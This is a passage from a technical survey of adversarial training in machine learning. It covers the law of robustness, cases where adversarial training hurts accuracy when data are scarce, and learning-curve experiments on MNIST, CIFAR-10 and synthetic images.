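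A well-known theorem seems to point the other way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider any model with p parameters that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level. They measure its robustness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. Up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise, this constant must be at least

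√(nd/p)

A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, d times as many as a fit of any kind.

The proof uses the fact that, under high-dimensional distributions such as Gaussians, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that a given function of this kind fits n noisy labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

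Bubeck and Sellke compare this with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on handwritten digits, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. They guess that the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which their law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative, but their prediction is closer than that of the classical rule of one parameter per sample, which would give tens of thousands.

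The two results are compatible. Bubeck and Sellke's inputs have a length of about 1, while Hassani and Javanmard's have a length of about √d. The longer inputs make all slopes smaller by a factor of √d, so the bound becomes √(n/N). A reasonably smooth fit then becomes possible in exactly the range where the ratio of N to n is fixed, as Hassani and Javanmard point out in their reply. They add that it isn't clear why a robust model should fit its training data that closely. The law doesn't apply to a model whose training error stays above the noise level. For example, a network with all weights at zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, regardless of its size.

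A smooth fit also doesn't guarantee good predictions. The memorising network above has a typical slope proportional to √(n/N), the same rate as in the law, so it uses its parameters about as well as the law allows. Yet on fresh inputs it does no better than predicting zero. Bubeck and Sellke's example of a smooth fit behaves the same way. It places a smooth bump at each training point, whose height is that point's label, and is zero everywhere else. Random points in high dimension are far apart, so nearly every fresh input falls outside all the bumps.

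Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". They also noted that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for so many parameters.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up that problem. One of their lemmas makes the conflict explicit. Take a model with Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error E, and let the adversary move inputs by up to ε. The robust training loss is then at most (√E + Lε)², while the robust test risk cannot be lower than the noise variance. The difference between robust test risk and robust training loss is therefore at least

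noise variance − (√E + Lε)²

For an exact fit with noise variance 0.25 and Lε = 0.2, the difference is at least 0.21. This lower bound is larger when the model that fits the noise is smoother, because smoothness reduces the error on attacked training points but doesn't remove the noise from fresh labels.

Adding parameters cannot always make a model smooth. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extended the law to arbitrary distributions on a bounded space and proved a second lower bound, of order n^(1/d), that holds for models of any size. This bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d, because the training points are then so close together that fitting their noisy labels requires steep slopes.

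Whether fitting the noise hurts also depends on the data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, under a distributional assumption, adversarially trained networks can fit noisy training data completely and still predict well under attack. In the random-features model, wide networks fail to do both because the attack makes memorising easier than learning the linear rule.

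### Other activations and trained features

The theorem covers only the shifted ReLU, but most of the argument does not depend on that choice. For another activation, the coefficient ½ becomes the activation's average slope, and the factor of ¼ in front of ‖θ‖² becomes the variance of its slope. A smooth activation would not need the argument about kinks. This suggests that any activation with a remainder that can memorise would behave qualitatively the same way, though nobody has proved this.

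Gaussian equivalence for random features can break down under quadratic instead of proportional scaling, the setting studied in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025). *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) trains the model on gradients as well as labels. It cites proofs of equivalence for deep random-features models and for losses that need not be convex, but reports no known rigorous proof of the gradient version it needs. Adversarial training also depends on gradients, but Hassani and Javanmard avoid this difficulty because only the gradient's length matters, and that length is nearly constant across training points.

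The fixed first layer remains the biggest difference from a real network, which could learn features that align with β and ignore other directions. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) updates the first layer with one gradient step before training the second, but does not include an adversary. Sabelli's exact dynamics from 2026 include the adversary, but only for models without hidden units. An exact formula for adversarial training with a learned first layer would have to handle both the adversary and the learned features, without the convexity that the comparison theorem requires.

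## Harm that comes from too few samples and that more data removes

In many of the models so far, defending against the attack means giving up something that helps on clean inputs, such as a weak feature or part of the length of w. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this conflict exists in a simple and natural setting. There is no conflict if an attack never changes the correct answer, because a model that always gives the correct answer is then the best one on both clean and attacked inputs. Adversarial training can still do harm in that case, but only while data are scarce.

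*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) proves for squared loss that one model can minimise both standard and robust risk. Let f* predict the average label at each input, and suppose the adversary can move an input only to points where f* has the same value. The attack then never changes the predictions of f*, so f* has equal standard and robust risk. Any other model has a standard risk at least as high as that of f*, and a robust risk at least as high as its own standard risk, so f* minimises both.

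Photographs may well be such a case. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in real image datasets are separated. They proved that, given this separation, a function that changes slowly around each image can be both accurate and robust. They attribute the accuracy that robust networks lose in practice to the training methods.

### A staircase learned from a few steps

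Raghunathan and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which the harm is easy to see. Most inputs are whole numbers from 0 to s − 1, but with a small probability δ an input is shifted left or right by ε, where ε is below 1/2. The label is the nearest whole number plus Gaussian noise, so the true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. For each whole number i, the adversary can move an input between i − ε, i and i + ε. These points all have the same average label, so the true function is the best model on both clean and attacked inputs.

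The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with enough pieces to match the staircase at every possible input. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the curve's squared second derivative. The ordinary and adversarial training problems are both convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain any difference between them.

An ordinary training set consists mostly of whole numbers, where the staircase meets the line y = x. A straight line has no curvature, so ordinary training learns a function close to this line. The line is correct at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and is wrong by only ε at the rare shifted inputs.

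The adversarially trained curve must also give the right value on both sides of each training input, so it is flat there and climbs in between. This makes it inaccurate at steps missing from the training set. If the curve must be flat at 0 and 3, and inputs 1 and 2 are missing, the smoothest curve passes through 0.78 at 1 and 2.22 at 2. Beyond the last step in the training set, the curve stays flat because a flat line has no curvature. A curve trained on steps 0 to 4 therefore predicts 4 at x = 9.

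In the simulations, five steps are common and each of the others is one-twentieth as likely as a common one. With ten steps in total, each rare step has a probability just under 1%. The next table gives the approximate error of the adversarially trained curve when it fits its training points exactly, there is no label noise, and ε is very small.

| n | chance that a given rare step is missing | expected squared error |
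|---|---|---|
| 40 | 68% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 38% | 0.019 |
| 250 | 9% | 0.0013 |
| 500 | 0.8% | 0.00008 |

The straight line has an error of δε², or 0.0001 for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. With 40 samples, the adversarially trained curve has about a thousand times the line's error, and with 500 it has slightly less error than the line. In the published simulations, which include label noise and tune the penalty for each model, the robust curve also has a higher error at first, but the gap closes as samples are added and the robust curve eventually has the lower error. Once the training set includes every step, the curve's flatness helps because it makes the curve correct at shifted inputs it has never seen. The gap also narrowed for networks trained on larger and larger parts of CIFAR-10.

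Raghunathan and colleagues note in an appendix that label noise does not contribute to this harm. It occurs only when the true function is more complicated than the simple one that fits most of the data. If all the steps have the same height, the true function is a straight line, and adversarial training either helps by averaging out label noise or, if there is no noise, makes no difference.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, extended the analysis to linear regression without label noise, again comparing the smoothest (here the shortest) exact fits. In their three-dimensional example, the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1), and the first two input coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variances 1 and 10. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The shortest coefficient vector w that fits it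 is (0, 0, 1), which gets the first coefficient wrong and has a standard risk of 1.

If the adversary replaces this input with (1, 1, 0), which also has label 1, the shortest w that fits both points is (½, ½, 1). This solution halves the error in the first coefficient but creates an error of ½ in the second, whose input varies much more. The standard risk rises to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, even though the added point's label is correct.

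They prove that this cannot happen if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training inputs and their perturbed versions together span the whole space. More data eventually satisfies the second condition. With d linearly independent training inputs and no noise, both models recover the true coefficients exactly. Unlabelled inputs can also close the gap if the ordinary model labels them and adversarial training then uses them.

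The harm can be large before that point. In one family of staircases with s steps, the number of samples grows in proportion to s, and the ratio of the robust curve's clean error to the ordinary curve's grows at least as fast as s².

### Exact fits and robust risk

With few samples, fitting the training data exactly can also raise robust risk. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, showed this with two linear models trained without an adversary: the shortest weight vector w that fits every label, and ridge regression, which does not fit the labels exactly.

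The labels are y = β·x with no noise, β has length 1, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1. At test time the adversary can add to the input any vector perpendicular to β with Euclidean length up to ε. These are the consistent attacks from the classification section, so β has zero robust risk.

Let R be the standard risk and P the squared length of the part of w perpendicular to β. In the proportional limit,

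robust risk = R + ε²P + 2√(2/π) ε√(PR)

This is the earlier regression formula, except that the attack affects only the perpendicular part of w. When n is below d, the shortest exact fit is the projection of β onto the space spanned by the training inputs. If a = n/d, then R = 1 − a and P = a(1 − a). For ridge regression, random matrix theory gives R and P for every penalty. The next table uses ε = 0.4, the value in the published curves, with the ridge penalty tuned to minimize robust risk.

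| n/d | exact fit: standard risk | exact fit: robust risk | ridge: standard risk | ridge: robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty lowers the robust risk by about 8% at n/d = 0.125, by less than 3% at 0.5 and hardly at all at 0.8. It lowers the risk more when attacks are stronger. At ε = 1 and n/d = 0.5, the exact fit has a robust risk of 1.31, while the best ridge model predicts zero everywhere and has a risk of 1.

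The first samples make the exact fit easier to attack. At ε = 0.4, its robust risk rises from 1 with no data to a peak of about 1.10 at 0.08 samples per dimension, then falls to zero at one sample per dimension (n = d).

A penalty is usually used to keep a model from fitting noise, but it also helps against the attack in this noiseless setting, because a small training set causes errors of its own. Many different vectors agree with β on n inputs, and the shortest of them misses part of β and has a spurious part perpendicular to it. At n/d = 0.5, the missing part and the spurious part each contribute 0.25 to the standard risk. The best penalty raises the missing part's contribution to 0.33 and reduces the spurious part's to 0.19. This slightly increases the standard risk, which counts both errors equally, but it weakens the attack, which works only through the spurious part.

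Donhauser and colleagues also studied classifiers trained adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks, with noiseless labels that depend on a single coordinate. In their simulations with 1,000 samples, eight dimensions per sample and ε = 0.1, logistic regression reached perfect accuracy on the attacked training points well before it converged. Training further, towards the robust maximum-margin classifier, raised both the clean and the robust error. A ridge penalty or early stopping avoided this increase.

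An ordinary attack of this size can push about 8% of inputs across the true boundary, which has the same effect as label noise. To rule this out as the cause, they repeated the training with attacks that cannot cross the boundary, and the robust errors were similar. They also derived the exact limits for both kinds of attack with the convex Gaussian minimax theorem. Flipping some of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalised model, though a well-tuned penalty worked better. The flipped labels made the data no longer robustly separable, so training could not reach the maximum-margin solution.

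### Attacks aimed at the signal

These results compare exact fits with penalised ones, whereas Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) compare adversarial training with ordinary training in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. They show that adversarial training can lead to higher error than ordinary training under the attack it trains against. This happens for what they call directed attacks, which concentrate on the information that identifies the class without removing it completely.

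In their linear model, the first coordinate of an input is yμ, with no noise, and the other d − 1 coordinates are pure Gaussian noise with variance 1. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, and by less than μ. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate is therefore always right, with or without an attack.

The theorem assumes n < d − 1. With so few samples, some direction in the noise coordinates separates the training labels perfectly by chance. Let v be the unit direction that separates them with the largest margin, κ. In the proportional limit, when d/n is large, κ is close to √(d/n − 1), so it grows as samples become scarcer.

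Logistic regression trained to convergence gives the maximum-margin classifier. An attack of size ε moves the first coordinate of every training point from μ to μ − ε (times the label) and leaves the noise coordinates alone. A classifier with weight a on the first coordinate and b along v then has a margin of a(μ − ε) + bκ, which is largest for

a : b = (μ − ε) : κ

Adversarial training therefore shifts weight from the signal to the noise. If the test attack has size ε′, the robust error is

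Φ( −(μ − ε)(μ − ε′) / κ )

which rises with every increase in the training attack ε. Setting ε′ = 0 gives the clean error, which rises too. Clarysse and colleagues prove that the robust error increases in this way for almost every training set, and that the same holds for small ℓ1 attacks, which in this model also hit the first coordinate. An ℓ2 attack, as before, leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged.

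The next table applies the formula to one of their settings, with μ = 3, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test attack of 2.5.

| training attack | clean error | predictions the attack can change | robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 35.1% | 45.4% |
| 2.5 | 36.5% | 21.3% | 47.7% |

The attack can change 21.3% of predictions after full-strength adversarial training, compared with 36.5% for the ordinary model. But the adversarially trained model is more stable partly because it ignores the signal, and many of its stable predictions are wrong.

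More data removes the harm, though not steadily. With μ = 6, d = 10,000 and an attack of 4 in both training and testing, the errors are

| n | clean error, ordinary | clean error, robust | robust error, ordinary | robust error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.4% | 29.6% | 29.6% | 42.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
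| 5,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The difference in robust error between the two models grows from 13 percentage points at n = 20 to 24 at n = 200, then disappears. With only 20 samples the ordinary model also does poorly, which limits how much worse adversarial training can be. Clarysse and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in simulations. Above about two samples per dimension, no direction in the noise separates the labels any more, and both methods put all their weight on the first coordinate.

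Their image experiments used visible attacks that left the object recognisable. In the first set, networks classified birds pasted onto random backgrounds as waterbirds or landbirds. The adversary could brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing the background. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than 200 training images and lowered it with more. Early stopping narrowed the difference but did not remove it. With 20 images and early stopping, the average robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

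The second set used 500 images from CIFAR-10, 50 per class, and an adversary that could black out any 2 × 2-pixel square. Each cell shows the percentage after ordinary training, followed by the percentage after adversarial training.

| network | clean error | predictions the attack can change | robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44, 52 | 50, 40 | 64, 66 |
| ResNet50 | 45, 53 | 47, 45 | 62, 68 |
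| VGG11 | 40, 48 | 43, 34 | 55, 63 |
| VGG16 | 41, 50 | 48, 42 | 60, 65 |

All four networks followed the pattern of the linear model. Their predictions became more stable, but their clean error rose by 8 or 9 points and their robust error by 2 to 8. A more thorough search for the worst square during training raised the robust error further, as the theory suggests, because a better search covers more of the object. With enough images, adversarial training again had the lower robust error.

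### Comparing the two optima

As n grows with d fixed, the gap tends to the difference in standard risk between the robust optimum and the standard optimum, the model with the lowest standard risk. Whether more data will close the gap therefore depends on whether the two optima are the same.

This reasoning requires both training methods to converge to their optima, which fitting the data exactly does not guarantee. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) finds that in nonparametric regression, every model that fits the data exactly loses robustness, and that more data can make this worse. The comparison must also use the same loss as the gap. For example, for the support vector machine on two Gaussian classes, the gap in error rate closes while the gap in hinge loss remains.

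If the two optima are the same, the gap must shrink to zero as n grows, even if it widens first. Examples are the staircase, the directed attacks, and the Gaussian mixture with a linear loss when the attack is weaker than every feature.

If the robust optimum has a higher standard risk than the standard optimum, the gap in standard risk converges to a positive value as the training set grows. This happens in the same mixture when the attack is stronger than a feature, and in linear regression with noisy labels under any ℓ2 attack.

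## Neural networks trained on growing datasets: do the predicted regimes appear?

Nobody can write down the standard or the robust optimum for photographs, so we can't predict from theory whether the gap will close. But the theory predicts different learning curves for the two cases, and researchers can look for them by training networks on larger and larger subsets of a dataset with ε fixed.

| as n grows | robust optimum worse on clean inputs | both optima the same |
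|---|---|---|
| gap in clean error (robust minus ordinary) | can start below zero, ends above it | can widen at first, ends at zero |
| robust model's clean error | can rise for good | can rise only for a time |
| robust model's error under attack | ends at its lowest possible value, perhaps after a peak | ends at its lowest possible value, perhaps after a peak |

In the first column, a gap that starts below zero means that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when data are scarce, as in linear regression with noisy labels. The staircase belongs in the second column.

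### Handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a selection of ImageNet photos in a few broad animal classes. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones, which is the pattern in the first column. The results were similar for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

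With all the training images, they measured the following accuracies. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

| dataset and attack | ordinary network, clean | robust network, clean | robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 99.31% | 99.24% | 88.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
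| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Min and colleagues cite the MNIST curves for ℓ2 attacks as a realistic case of clean error rising with more data. Tsipras and colleagues make a weaker claim about these curves, that the robust network's accuracy drops below the ordinary network's. This can happen while both networks improve, so their description supports a widening gap but does not show whether the robust network ever gets worse.

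Even the widening gap is uncertain on MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on between 120 and 60,000 digits, with an ℓ∞ attack of 0.3. Adversarial training gave lower clean error than ordinary training, mostly when data were scarce, and with more data both reached the same small error. They attribute the accuracy loss that Tsipras and colleagues found to incomplete training. With a different random initialisation, adversarial training converged faster and clean accuracy did not drop, and accuracy under attack was 91%. The initialisation hardly affected ordinary training.

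The exact formulas do not cover a loss of accuracy caused by incomplete training. Raghunathan and colleagues did not try ℓ2 attacks, so the rerun does not show whether incomplete training caused the loss under those attacks. But at ε = 1.5 the loss in the table is only 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 test images.

### CIFAR-10 and the direction of the gap

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, a standard 40-layer image network, and ℓ∞ attacks of size 1/255 to 4/255. They trained on 1,250 to 50,000 images, for 200 passes through the data. Every network fitted all its clean training images, and most of the robust networks also fitted over 98% of the attacked images.

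The gap in clean test error narrowed as the training set grew. With only 100 images, the robust network was sometimes slightly better than the ordinary one. These results suggest that the gap starts around or below zero, widens over the first thousand or so images and then narrows, which fits the second column.

Min and colleagues also cite a later version of this plot as evidence that more data can raise clean error. But Raghunathan and colleagues' 2020 caption for it describes a gap between the robust and ordinary networks' errors that shrinks as the training set grows. The robust network's error could rise while the gap shrank only if the ordinary network's error rose even faster, and nothing suggests that it did. Neither plot therefore shows the harmful regime.

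Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate the trend and expect the gap on CIFAR-10 to vanish with enough data. But their strongest attack used half the usual perturbation size of 8/255. Also, a gap that levels off just above zero would look much the same over this range of n.

### Hundreds of millions of images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so going further requires synthetic ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. They described the test loss with a formula of the kind used for language models,

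loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The formula accurately predicted the losses on two sets of generated images that were left out of the fit. When A and B are positive, its predicted loss can only fall as D grows, so a large rise in the measured losses would have made the fit poor. A small rise in clean loss could still have gone unnoticed, because the test loss is a weighted mixture of clean and robust loss.

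These runs also differ from most of the exact models because they use nearly every image only once. In linear regression, one-pass training with small steps has no double-descent peak, so the smooth decline is expected. The decline is little evidence of how networks behave when they pass over a small dataset hundreds of times. Because images are rarely repeated, adding more also lengthens training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

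Their best network, trained on 300 million different synthetic images mixed with the real ones, classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has nearly the same clean accuracy and is about 1.6 percentage points better under attack. Both exceed the 92.20% clean accuracy of the ordinary network that Tsipras and colleagues trained in 2018. Most of the clean accuracy that their robust network lost in training to withstand attacks of size 8/255 was therefore avoidable. It is harder to say how much of the recovery is due to data, since the newer networks are also much larger and use a different training loss.

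On clean images, the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison is still almost six percentage points more accurate than the robust network trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides. This is some evidence against the extrapolation to a zero gap, but the synthetic images are imperfect substitutes for real ones. For one of their best image generators, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the loss would level off at 0.56 with unlimited data and model size, compared with 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator.

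Robust accuracy improves with data and network size, as the models predict, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues expect it to level off near 90%. They estimate that, even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time.

### Other measurements of robustness and scale

Two more recent lines of work measure robustness across much larger ranges of data or model size, but they test the predictions less directly. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowers the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average. In a longer version of the study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 13.4 percentage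 points.

The attacks include random noise, masks, image corruptions and changes of style, and none uses knowledge of the model's internals. The models differ in architecture and training method, and the study does not compare adversarial with ordinary training at each size. It therefore supports a general link between data and robustness but does not address the gap in clean error.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* finds that larger language models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but they benefit more from each adversarial training example. A learning curve measured with a small network may therefore be too pessimistic for a large one.

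### Peaks where the network can just fit its data

The exact models also predict a temporary rise in error when the model can only just fit its training set. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for this in neural networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which it reaches almost zero training error. This number depends on the data, the length of training and the size of the network. They conjecture that when this number is close to the training set size n, making the model more complex can raise the test error.

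Most of the experiments in "Deep Double Descent" involve no adversary. In translation from German to English, some transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. For image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, test error plateaued instead, and at some network sizes four times as many images did not lower it. For a random-features model with 1,000 features, trained on small images of clothing, test error peaked at 1,000 samples, as the exact formulas predict.

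The rise depended on training to completion. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each translation run at its best point, more data helped at every model size. They never saw extra data hurt under optimal early stopping in any experiment, though they know of no reason why it couldn't. Stopping early keeps the network from fitting its training set exactly, much as a ridge penalty does in regression. People often stop adversarial training early anyway, because robust test error tends to increase late in training.

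They also trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially for 800 passes through 25,000 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 and 1.0. As the networks got wider, the robust test error rose to a prominent peak and then fell. When ResNet-18s are trained on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images without attacks, the test error shows only a plateau. Attacks make the training set harder to fit, so a peak is expected even without label noise. The random-features formulas have a similar peak in robust risk as the number of features grows.

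These adversarial runs keep n fixed, so they do not show whether extra data raises robust error. Under ordinary training, the peak moved to larger networks as the dataset grew. If the same happens under adversarial training, a network just past the peak at 25,000 images could be at the peak with 50,000 and have a higher robust error. Repeating the runs on the full dataset would test this.

### Measuring an attack against the signal

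In the Gaussian mixture with a linear loss, the most important factor is whether ε is larger or smaller than μ, the distance from a feature's class mean to the midpoint between the classes. Min and colleagues show that the shape of one feature's learning curve depends only on ε/μ and √n·μ/σ. The same is true of the corrected solution. Applying the result to images requires deciding what counts as a feature and then finding values of μ and σ.

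The simplest feature to use is a single pixel. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in 70% of handwritten 7s and 20% of 5s, and otherwise black (0). Its class means are 0.7 and 0.2, so μ, half their difference, is 0.25. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.2 gives ε/μ = 0.8, and an attack of 0.3 gives 1.2, so the pixel is useful to a robust linear classifier only under the first attack.

Tsipras and colleagues checked this kind of threshold on real 5s and 7s, with a linear classifier and ε = 0.2. The ordinary classifier used even pixels that barely correlate with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, set by ε, which agrees with the direct solution of the linear-loss problem. (The accuracies printed for the robust classifier can't all be right, because the test accuracy under attack, 74.65%, is higher than the clean one, 70.05%.)

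The pixel view also suggests which training-set sizes to check for rising clean error. In the linear-loss model, the rise occurs while sampling noise still lifts some weak features above the threshold. A pixel value between 0 and 1, measured from ½, has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the random error in its average over n images is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 at n = 100 and about 0.016 at n = 1,000. A pixel whose signal is 0.05 below ε can pass the threshold by chance up to 16% of the time with 100 images, but less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000. For such pixels, the stage where more data hurts would be almost over at the smallest training-set sizes used in most image experiments.

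But the ratio can change completely with the choice of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose two classes have μ = 0.02 in every one of them, and consider an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5:

- The attack can spend its whole length on one value and move it by 0.5, which is 25 times the signal.
- If the feature is the position of the image along the line between the two class means, the signal is 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.11. The attack can still move it by only 0.5, which is 0.45 times the signal.

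The data and the attack are the same in both cases, but the first ratio is far into the strong regime and the second is well below the threshold. Under an ℓ∞ attack, however, no linear feature can have a better ratio than the best single pixel. The attack can move a weighted sum of pixels by ε times the total of its absolute weights, and the signal of the weighted sum is at most that total times the largest pixel signal.

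A nonlinear feature can. For example, two neighbouring pixels might have values 0.7 and 0.3 in one class, in either order with equal probability, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other. Each pixel has a mean of 0.5 in both classes, so its signal is zero and the ratio of attack strength to signal is infinite. The absolute difference between the pixels, a simple edge detector, is 0.4 in the first class and 0 in the second, so its μ is 0.2. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can change this difference by at most 16/255, or 0.063, so the ratio of attack strength to signal is 0.31.

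For a feature inside a neural network, the corresponding ratio is the largest change an attack can cause in the feature, divided by half the distance between its class means. One could estimate it by running an attack that targets the feature, but the result would describe only that network, because training on more images or against a stronger attack changes the features. For example, Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels with the most influence on a robust network's loss trace edges and other visible parts of the object, while for an ordinary network they look like noise. The formulas can't predict at which n a regime begins in a network, because μ is fixed before training in the exact models but depends partly on training in a network.

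### Whether practical attacks are weak

Min and colleagues assume that real attacks are generally weaker than the signal. If the signal means the visible difference between classes, this seems true of 8/255 attacks on most CIFAR-10 images, but there are exceptions.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and the AI model GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They judged that 727 of these images, about 7% of the whole test set, no longer showed the labelled object clearly or showed an object of another class. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people could recognise every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

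The study is small, and the labellers knew its purpose. Still, it weakens the assumption that attacks of this size never change the correct answer, and the prediction of a vanishing gap depends on that assumption. The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured does not contradict the study, because an attacked picture of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any deer photograph in the dataset.

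### How to run and read such experiments

A plot of the gap alone can be misleading. In the MNIST experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, the gap rises from below zero to about zero as n grows, although both networks improve. Plotting the clean and robust errors of both networks against n shows this improvement. Small training sets, down to about a hundred images, are worth including because much of the interesting behaviour in the simple models occurs when n is small.

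The training settings should also change with n. Early stopping removed the harm from extra data in the translation experiments. A comparison that uses the same number of passes over the data at every n may show a peak that a tuned run would avoid. Bartoldson and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size at different dataset sizes, and chose a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images and 0.1 for 300 million.

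The case for retuning the attack strength as the dataset grows comes from linear models, where the training ε that gives the lowest robust error falls with more data. Trying a few values of ε at each training-set size would show whether networks behave the same way on a given dataset. Training on a mix of clean and attacked images also changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% by using half of each, while robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

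If labels are the limiting factor, adding images labelled by an ordinary network can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 this method, called robust self-training, improved on plain adversarial training in both measures at every labelled sample size they tried, with the largest gains when labelled images were scarce. In the full-data results they list, it raises clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 62.5%.
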